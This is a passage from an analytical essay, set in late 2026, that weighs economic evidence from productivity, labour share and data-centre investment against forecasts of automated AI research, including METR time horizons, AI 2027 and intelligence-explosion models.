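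The record low is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share that has been drifting down since about 2000 will often set a new low. The latest drop was fast. Hiring Lab had reported a share of 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026, which was also a record low at the time. But the two figures come from different releases, and revisions could easily change the gap between them.

Productivity is harder to interpret, and a single quarter's figure is not enough to infer a singularity or rule one out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour worked rose at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and a preliminary 1.4 percent in the second. In the third quarter it rose by 4.9 percent, the most since 2020. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the first estimate for that quarter a month earlier,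 so one revision added more than a percentage point. The Bureau also raised its figures for 2024 and 2025 after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

Productivity growth is steadier over longer periods. US productivity rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. Growth has therefore recovered from its average of 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 to about its average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent. Manufacturing is an exception, with productivity growth of only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

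There may have been no improvement by Nordhaus's preferred measure. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a version of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing people and equipment harder. This measure grew by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

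Investment in computing is the only statistic that has changed dramatically. The US now spends about 2.5 percent of its output, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and their equipment, according to Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He notes that this already exceeds the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Other private investment has meanwhile fallen from 16.8 percent of output in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, so data centres and their equipment receive about one dollar in seven of private investment. Nordhaus also counted software and research as information capital, which would raise the proportion, but it would still be far below the near-total share his model predicts.

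Furman estimates that the data centre boom has raised US output by only about 0.3 percent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and compared actual spending with its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending amounted to 1.3 percent of output, but about 1 percentage point of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to what the US produces. Including the effect of the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more, raises the total to 0.6 percent. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks those gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

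A year earlier, Furman had given nearly the opposite impression when he calculated that, without data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the figure in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. The two findings are compatible because the 2025 figure only leaves a category out of the total, while the 2026 estimate accounts for what would have happened without the boom. Less spending on data centres would have meant fewer imports and lower interest rates, and some other investment would have gone ahead.

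### Jobs and wages

Nordhaus's six tests did not include employment, where many people would expect to notice machines taking over. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the US labour market as small and somewhat mixed so far, and find that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

Some large American technology companies have said they laid people off because AI had made them more productive. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news article, the economist Ilian Mihov gives the simpler explanation that the companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic. Furman says in the same article that disruption has appeared among young workers and in certain industries, but has not spread widely.

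In Nordhaus's basic model, everyone keeps a job and wages rise faster and faster, so even if AI started to destroy jobs on a large scale, that would not mean a singularity is near. Real hourly pay in the US rose by only 0.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Nordhaus also considered an economy with two kinds of worker, where machines can fully replace one kind. Those workers' pay falls along with the price of the machines, and they may leave the labour market. His example is the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", people with a rare talent for adding columns of figures, whose skill lost its value around 1900 when mechanical calculators arrived. A loss of office jobs would fit this version of the model, but no singularity followed when the lightning calculators lost their livelihood.

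### How much warning the statistics would give

Nordhaus was confident that a takeover by capital "will flash warning signals" long before it happened. The length of the warning depends heavily on how fast the machines improve. At his elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker has to grow about 1,760-fold for capital's share of income to rise from 47 to 80 percent. That takes 78 years at 10 percent a year, in line with his forecast, but only 11 years if effective capital doubles every year. Annual doubling is not realistic for the whole capital stock, which includes many buildings, but the comparison shows that the century of warning comes from assuming slow improvement.

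The elasticity is a bigger problem. Like the demand for computing, Nordhaus's estimate describes older machines, which could not write a program or read an X-ray, but he applied it to machines that might do any mental work. He accepted that the elasticity might change and that past data could not show how far information can replace people.

In an online discussion of the published article, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant made a related complaint, that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and made stronger assumptions about technology than Roodman had. Another accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, and put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50 percent on economic grounds alone. That seems a fair use of the tests, which lower the probability somewhat but can't justify a date of 2100 to anyone who expects AI to do things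 that computers never did before 2014.

Another weakness of Nordhaus's tests is delay. If machines took over AI research tomorrow, it would at first affect a few companies with a tiny fraction of the country's workers. National accounts mostly record what companies sell and invest, so faster research would appear in them only after it had produced something customers wanted. Measurements inside AI companies should show the handover much sooner.

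Customers also need time to learn to use AI. In the article by 冯, Furman sorts firms into three groups. Most have not yet used AI on any scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have seen no results yet, so their measured productivity has fallen. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a lot. On this account, even a very powerful technology should produce weak productivity figures at first. Nordhaus quotes Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth eventually picked up, but it was nowhere near explosive, so a delay is not evidence that a singularity will follow. Furman expects AI to raise productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to 10 percent.

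The tests can also give a false alarm, most likely because of the AI investment boom. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the projected construction would cost an average of 3.6 percent of US output a year between 2025 and 2032. That is a larger share than Americans spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms at the height of each boom. Spending on this scale could turn the fourth and fifth tests positive even if the machines replaced hardly anyone, because both tests measure how much capital people have bought, whether or not the investment was sound.

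Prices help to distinguish substitution from a boom. In Nordhaus's mechanism, businesses buy so much more information capital as its price falls that it takes over. But Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and some other inputs to data centres have become more expensive. Part of the rise in spending therefore reflects scarcity, which is a sign of a boom rather than substitution.

The strongest evidence against Nordhaus's verdict would be a fast and lasting fall in labour's share of income. For capital's share to reach 80 percent by 2040, labour's share would have to fall by about 2.3 percentage points a year, five times the trend he measured. Three or four years at that pace would be hard to dismiss, especially if total factor productivity were also growing faster than in the 1950s and the gains had spread to manufacturing and health care. Rapidly rising real wages would strengthen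 the case, though people worried about jobs might expect the opposite.

Nordhaus's verdict would gain support if computing remained abundant and widely used for several years while total factor productivity kept growing at 1 percent or less. A collapse in data centre spending would be weaker support than it might seem, since investors can overpay for a technology that later transforms the economy. Data from late 2026 mostly favour Nordhaus. Labour's share is falling only slightly faster than he projected, productivity growth is ordinary, and the only measure that has clearly departed from its past pattern reflects what investors expect AI to do.

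## Dating the automation of AI research: from biological anchors to AI 2027

National accounts would be slow to show that machines had taken over AI research, so many recent forecasters have tried to date the takeover directly. They forecast when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems can design, build and test better AI systems without needing human researchers. They mostly don't date the economic change that would follow. They rely on short, recent data series, such as the computing power used to train AI or the length of the tasks it can finish.

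### The computing needed to train a brain

In a 2020 report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast the arrival of AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean world economic growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a machine to be as capable as a brain. Training such a machine usually takes much more computing than running one as fast as a brain, the milestone Kurzweil had tried to date.

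Several comparisons with biology gave her estimates of the amount. At the low end was the computing that a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. At the high end was all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41. She then estimated what the largest AI project could buy in each future year:

effective computing = budget × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

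The last factor represents better algorithms as extra hardware. After weighting the comparisons by her confidence in each, Cotra put the chance of such AI by 2050 at about 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on how fast the three factors grow. If the goal requires ten billion times as much effective computing as today's largest project uses, and the product of the factors grows 2.4-fold a year, closing the gap takes 26 years. By 2025 the pace was much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the computing used for training grows about 4.5-fold a year and that algorithms improve about threefold. The combined rate of 13.5-fold a year would close the same gap in under nine years.

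Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report covered explosive growth, then built a model in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. With his settings, the model also gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model with recent data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

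Faster growth in computing is a good reason to move such a forecast earlier, but it doesn't show how much computing is enough. The amounts implied by Cotra's lowest and highest comparisons differ by a factor of 10^17. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 20 times the lowest figure, and world economic growth did not speed up. By then, AI systems could do enough useful work for researchers to measure their abilities directly.

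### Measuring AI by the length of the job

The most influential measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and now employs Cotra. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each. It has an AI system attempt them all, then fits an S-shaped curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A time horizon of five hours means the system succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert five hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. METR also calculates a shorter horizon for 80 percent success.

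Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but researchers disagree about the rate. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days across all models since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already noticed faster growth in recent models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, noticed it too.

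| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Chan and colleagues | 2024 onwards | about 3 months | 16-fold |

Part of the acceleration may be temporary. In 2024 AI companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when this training takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly. That is plausible, but growth had not slowed by spring 2026.

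By then the more pressing problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how this affected one of her forecasts. In January 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contains few very long tasks and METR often has to guess how long people would take to complete them.

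METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". An early version of the next major Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored at least 16 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed the January suite as the current one. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to pay experts to spend weeks on each. The measure has therefore become less precise at a time when forecasters especially want to know whether growth is speeding up.

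### From a doubling time to a date

The basic extrapolation needs a starting point, a doubling time and a target. The starting point here is a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000, a six-month project takes 1,000 hours, which is 83 times the starting point, or 6.4 doublings away. The table gives the month when the time horizon would reach each target.

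| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 6 months | 6.4 | October 2029 | March 2028 |
| 1 year | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |
| 3 years | 9.0 | April 2031 | January 2029 |

The faster trend reaches the six-month target 19 months sooner. Raising the target from one year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, so the choice of target matters less than one might expect. The starting point matters about as much as the trend. With a doubling time of four months, starting from the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of the bottom makes every date about 15 months earlier.

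Chan and colleagues made a similar calculation in September 2026 and concluded that by mid-2028 AI systems could complete tasks that take experts several months, including many AI research projects. Their date is later than their doubling time implies. Starting from 12 hours, task length would reach six months by September 2027 at that rate, and by May 2028 with a doubling time of 4.3 months.

They call the extrapolation tentative. Even if the date is right, completing half of the months-long projects in a test is much easier than running a laboratory without people, because someone still has to choose the projects and identify the ones that failed.

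Time horizons also vary widely with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon at about 20 times METR's figure for software tasks whose results are easy to check. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it seems to be a half to a third of METR's figure. A factor of 20 equals 17 months of growth at the faster rate. AI research includes both kinds of work, so no single time horizon describes how much of it AI can do.

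### How AI 2027 got its date

The best-known forecast built on METR's trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence in the course of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who wrote about von Foerster's cancelled singularity. Their co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because people who predicted an AI takeover rarely worked out what one would look like.

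The story rested on a two-part calculation. The first part estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do as much for a company as its programmers would if each were as good as the best of them, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The forecasters extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success until it reached a length they considered sufficient, and allowed for AI speeding up research. With typical settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 if each doubling of task length was easier than the last, and in September 2028 if every doubling was equally hard.

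The second part covered the steps from there to superintelligence: an AI researcher as good as the best human one, then a far better AI researcher, and finally AI far better than people at nearly everything. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how many times faster AI would make the work. If people would need four years for a step, and AI speeds up research 5-fold at the beginning and 25-fold at the end, the step takes only four or five months. Several steps that would have taken people decades can then fit into a year, if the multipliers are right.

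The title AI 2027 led many readers to think that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was the most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because superintelligence might be delayed by decades but could not arrive much before 2027. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he could not identify.

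### Five years later, then sooner again

In December 2025, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model that moved its forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 on Lifland's typical settings. Very little of this five-year delay came from new evidence about AI. About two years came from assuming that AI helps researchers less before it can do all the programming. The rest came in roughly equal parts from revising estimates of the time-horizon trend, assuming slower growth in computing and staff, and counting the computing that experiments use.

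One mistake was that the forecasters had assumed, without noticing, that ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff and Kremer made the same assumption. The forecasters also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder.

The new model, the AI Futures Model, divides the handover from people to machines into stages. In the first, an "automated coder" can replace a company's entire programming staff, but people still supply "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from them. When AI also matches the best human researchers at research taste, it becomes a "superhuman AI researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers. This second milestone corresponds to AI research automation.

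The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgement and revise their forecasts every few months. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, first gave his own forecast in August 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
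| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mainly technical reasons for the April revision. METR's new tasks showed faster growth, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the target from a time horizon of three years at 80 percent success to one year. In December he had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

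By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

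This target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but measurements of uplift are poor. Kokotajlo guessed 2, while an experiment by METR found between 1.04 and 1.2, and answers to a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The Anthropic surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring Kokotajlo's date forward to November 2027. The forecasters agreed that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argued that this would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration was growing.

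A third method extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. However, the agreement is modest evidence, because one person chose all the inputs and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. In August the forecasters clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

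The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's study of research inside Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028.

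They used several methods, most of which gave a date in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already handled gave late 2027, and self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. Among their simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

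That last result deserves the least weight because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that happened to match one estimate, and the forecasters could not firmly explain why their model had been so wrong. The simpler extrapolations are better evidence for 2027 or 2028, though most use data from a single company.

### How the scenario has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their *AI 2027* scenario with real events and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75 percent in July, and AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. In the scenario, programming is automated about 1.75 years after publication. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, this would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027.

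The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters estimated that the uplift from AI had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One of them answered that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80 percent of its predicted level, had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence of whether AI speeds up research.

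In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. An estimate nine months earlier had put it far behind. So large a change in that time is unlikely, so at least one of the estimates is probably badly wrong. The scenario's broad direction has held up well, and coding agents spread in early 2026 as it described. Its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026 did not come true.

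### Curves that bend upwards

The shape of the curve is the most disputed part of these models. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so they prefer a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

A small change of this kind has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. All the doublings then take a total of 4/0.1, or 40 months. Starting in February 2026, the time horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, regardless of what task length is considered sufficient. This is a finite-time singularity, like von Foerster's, and it comes from an assumption about the shape of the curve that can hardly be tested with a few years of noisy data.

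METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable parameters, and that changing just one, which controls how the difficulty of doublings changes, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters and predicts nearly complete automation in about 2032. It was published in February 2026, before much of the evidence that led the other forecasters to change their dates.

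Kokotajlo had partly conceded the point in December 2025. He wrote that with steady doublings his date for the automated coder would slip by five years, to 2034, although a four-month doubling time would bring it back to 2030. He also said he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, but knew of no better evidence. Switching to coding uplift was a reasonable response, since the forecast then depends much less on whether the curve bends and more on how uplift is measured.

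*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes up that second dispute. A laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's experimental computing grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would speed up progress 1.24-fold, so it would be a mistake to credit AI with most of the acceleration. He also doubts that researchers who report enormous gains from AI would give up nearly all their colleagues to keep it.

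He also objects that an AI that can do all AI research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work, so evidence about when AI research will be automated does not establish when other work will be. This seems right, and it applies more to the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything than to that of a superhuman AI researcher.

Others took METR's study as strong evidence for shorter timelines. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation of AI research is closer, and approaching faster, than he had thought. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. The disagreement is now partly over whether research automation is one year away or several, whereas Cotra's 2020 forecast was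 in decades.

### What happens around parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not require an exact date. They ask how quickly AI would go from doing as much research thinking as people to doing far more. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. The efficiency of AI systems improves about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year.

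They describe this as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400 percent, and human effort grows by 4 percent. The argument also works if we compare doubling times, which gives a ratio of about 80, since AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years.

Suppose the first AI systems to match human experts together do the work of 100,000 researchers, while about 10 million people do research worldwide. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it matches the human total in about 17 months, and a year later AI does 25 times as much research as people. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a conservative case, in which training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, so AI catches up in just under three years and does five times as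 much research as people a year after that.

So if AI reaches parity at all, people would probably provide most of the world's research thinking for only a few more years. This supports a fairly sharp handover, but it does not show when parity will come. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. They based this on the growth of AI's abilities, including METR's trend, which is much the same evidence that *AI 2027* used.

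The argument also covers only how much thinking AI does, while the resulting progress depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

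## Whether automated AI research would produce a singularity date at all

If AI systems take over all AI research, better software will let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But ideas for improving the software will also get harder to find. If the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, progress will keep speeding up without any more people or chips. If it doesn't, progress will slow down, and full automation, whenever it comes, will not lead to a singularity.

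### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function shows where the dividing line falls. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, A, and the growth rate of A is

(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. At exactly 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it slows down.

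r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, quality doubles one and a half times, which is more than enough to double the AI workforce again. If r is 0.5, quality goes through only half a doubling, and the process gradually stops.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. In terms of the r used here, that exponent is 1 + β(r − 1). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.5 and Ord's figure is 1.2. Both measures cross 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates.

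### Ten times faster in 17 months

The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared the number of published papers in three fields with estimates of how quickly algorithms in those fields had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

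Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Under the formula, software quality becomes infinite less than two months later.

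The 17 months start when AI takes over all the research, so predicting a calendar date also requires predicting when that will happen. The wait depends heavily on r and on how long the first doubling takes. The table keeps β at 1.01 and shows how many months pass before progress is ten times faster. The nine-month column roughly corresponds to how quickly the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen since 2019.

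| r | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | never | never |
| 1.1 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1.39 | 17 | 34 |
| 1.9 | 9 | 17 |

The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but economists normally assume λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the 17 months become 23 months.

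### What the estimates rest on

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. A count of papers on language misses some of the work behind language models, such as the development of residual connections, a way of wiring deep networks that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that including more outside research might raise r, because research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies.

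Ho and Whitfill also tried data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times more efficient to train each year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, so research inputs as a whole grew 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly less often than inputs did, and r is about 0.96, just too low for acceleration.

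Chan and colleagues point out that all the data come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates. However, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

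Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires that the range of research tasks AI can do grows fast enough and that the cost of running AI on tasks it can already do falls fast enough. Rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

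Each condition has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95 percent intervals extend well below 1, so the existing data can't show whether either true value is above or below 1. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

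### Computing for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. The equation for r leaves this out, and it could reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill considered a simple case in which research effort depends on both computing for experiments, K, and labour, L:

research effort = K^(2/3) L^(1/3)

The exponents are based on how AI companies divide their research spending between computing and people. If computing (K) stays fixed, a company needs eight times as many AI researchers to double its research effort. This divides r by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to 0.4 to 0.63, which is too low for an explosion.

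The penalty is smaller if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, because researchers can then run more experiments on the same chips. However, they may need to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models. In that case, better software would increase the effective size of those models as fast as it reduced the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so companies could run no more useful experiments than before.

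Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. They fitted two versions of a formula for how the two combine. One version implies that labour can readily replace computing, while the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, implies that it can hardly do so at all. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets of random sizes and comparing what they discover. This would be much better evidence than company totals, though testing ideas at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model.

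Even a strict limit on experiments could leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a common formula in which labour can only partly replace computing. Under this formula, a company that added an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers today would speed up its software progress about 30-fold. This limit rules out a finite-time singularity, but a decade of progress at the current pace would take four months.

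### Whether the returns would last

Chan and colleagues hold r constant while software improves several hundredfold. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar assumption in 2010. His proportionality thesis holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable.

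The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in a paper that Harris summarises. He argues that Turing's case can show at most that the thesis holds at one level of intelligence, while a singularity requires it to hold at every level on the way there. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not invent the computer.

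Thorstad also doubts that progress in AI keeps up with its inputs. Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains.

The chess example is weaker than it looks because whether returns are diminishing depends on the scale used. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating therefore means that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially.

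The best reply to Thorstad's general argument is that the growth equations already include diminishing returns, measured by β, and that progress still accelerates if λ is larger than β. A commenter made this point under Harris's summary. Someone who appears to be Thorstad responded that the paper never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as a reason to require an argument strong enough to outweigh them.

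The estimates of r are the right kind of argument, but not a strong one. They don't need to hold at every level of intelligence. For progress to become ten times faster, r only has to stay near 1.39 while software improves about 360-fold, which is less than the 700-fold improvement in training a GPT-2 equivalent since 2019. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Thorstad's objection is convincing against endless growth, but much less so against a tenfold acceleration.

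### The time around the loop

A company has to find an improvement, build it into an AI model and put the model to work before the next round of improvement can begin. The equation leaves out this delay, so in it a better AI system speeds up research the instant it is invented. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

His argument starts with the continuous equation dA/dt = A log(A), which gives the double exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred. A grows faster than any exponential, but the time it takes to reach a given level is log(log(A)) minus a constant. That time has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth like this might occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose. It is a rare case among continuous equations, since replacing log(A) with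 its square produces a singularity.

When gains arrive in separate rounds, growth without a singularity date becomes the normal case. Suppose A follows the equation dA/dt = A², starting at 1, with time measured in rounds. If A grows continuously, it reaches infinity after exactly one round. If the gains arrive only at the end of each round, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five rounds. It is still finite, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

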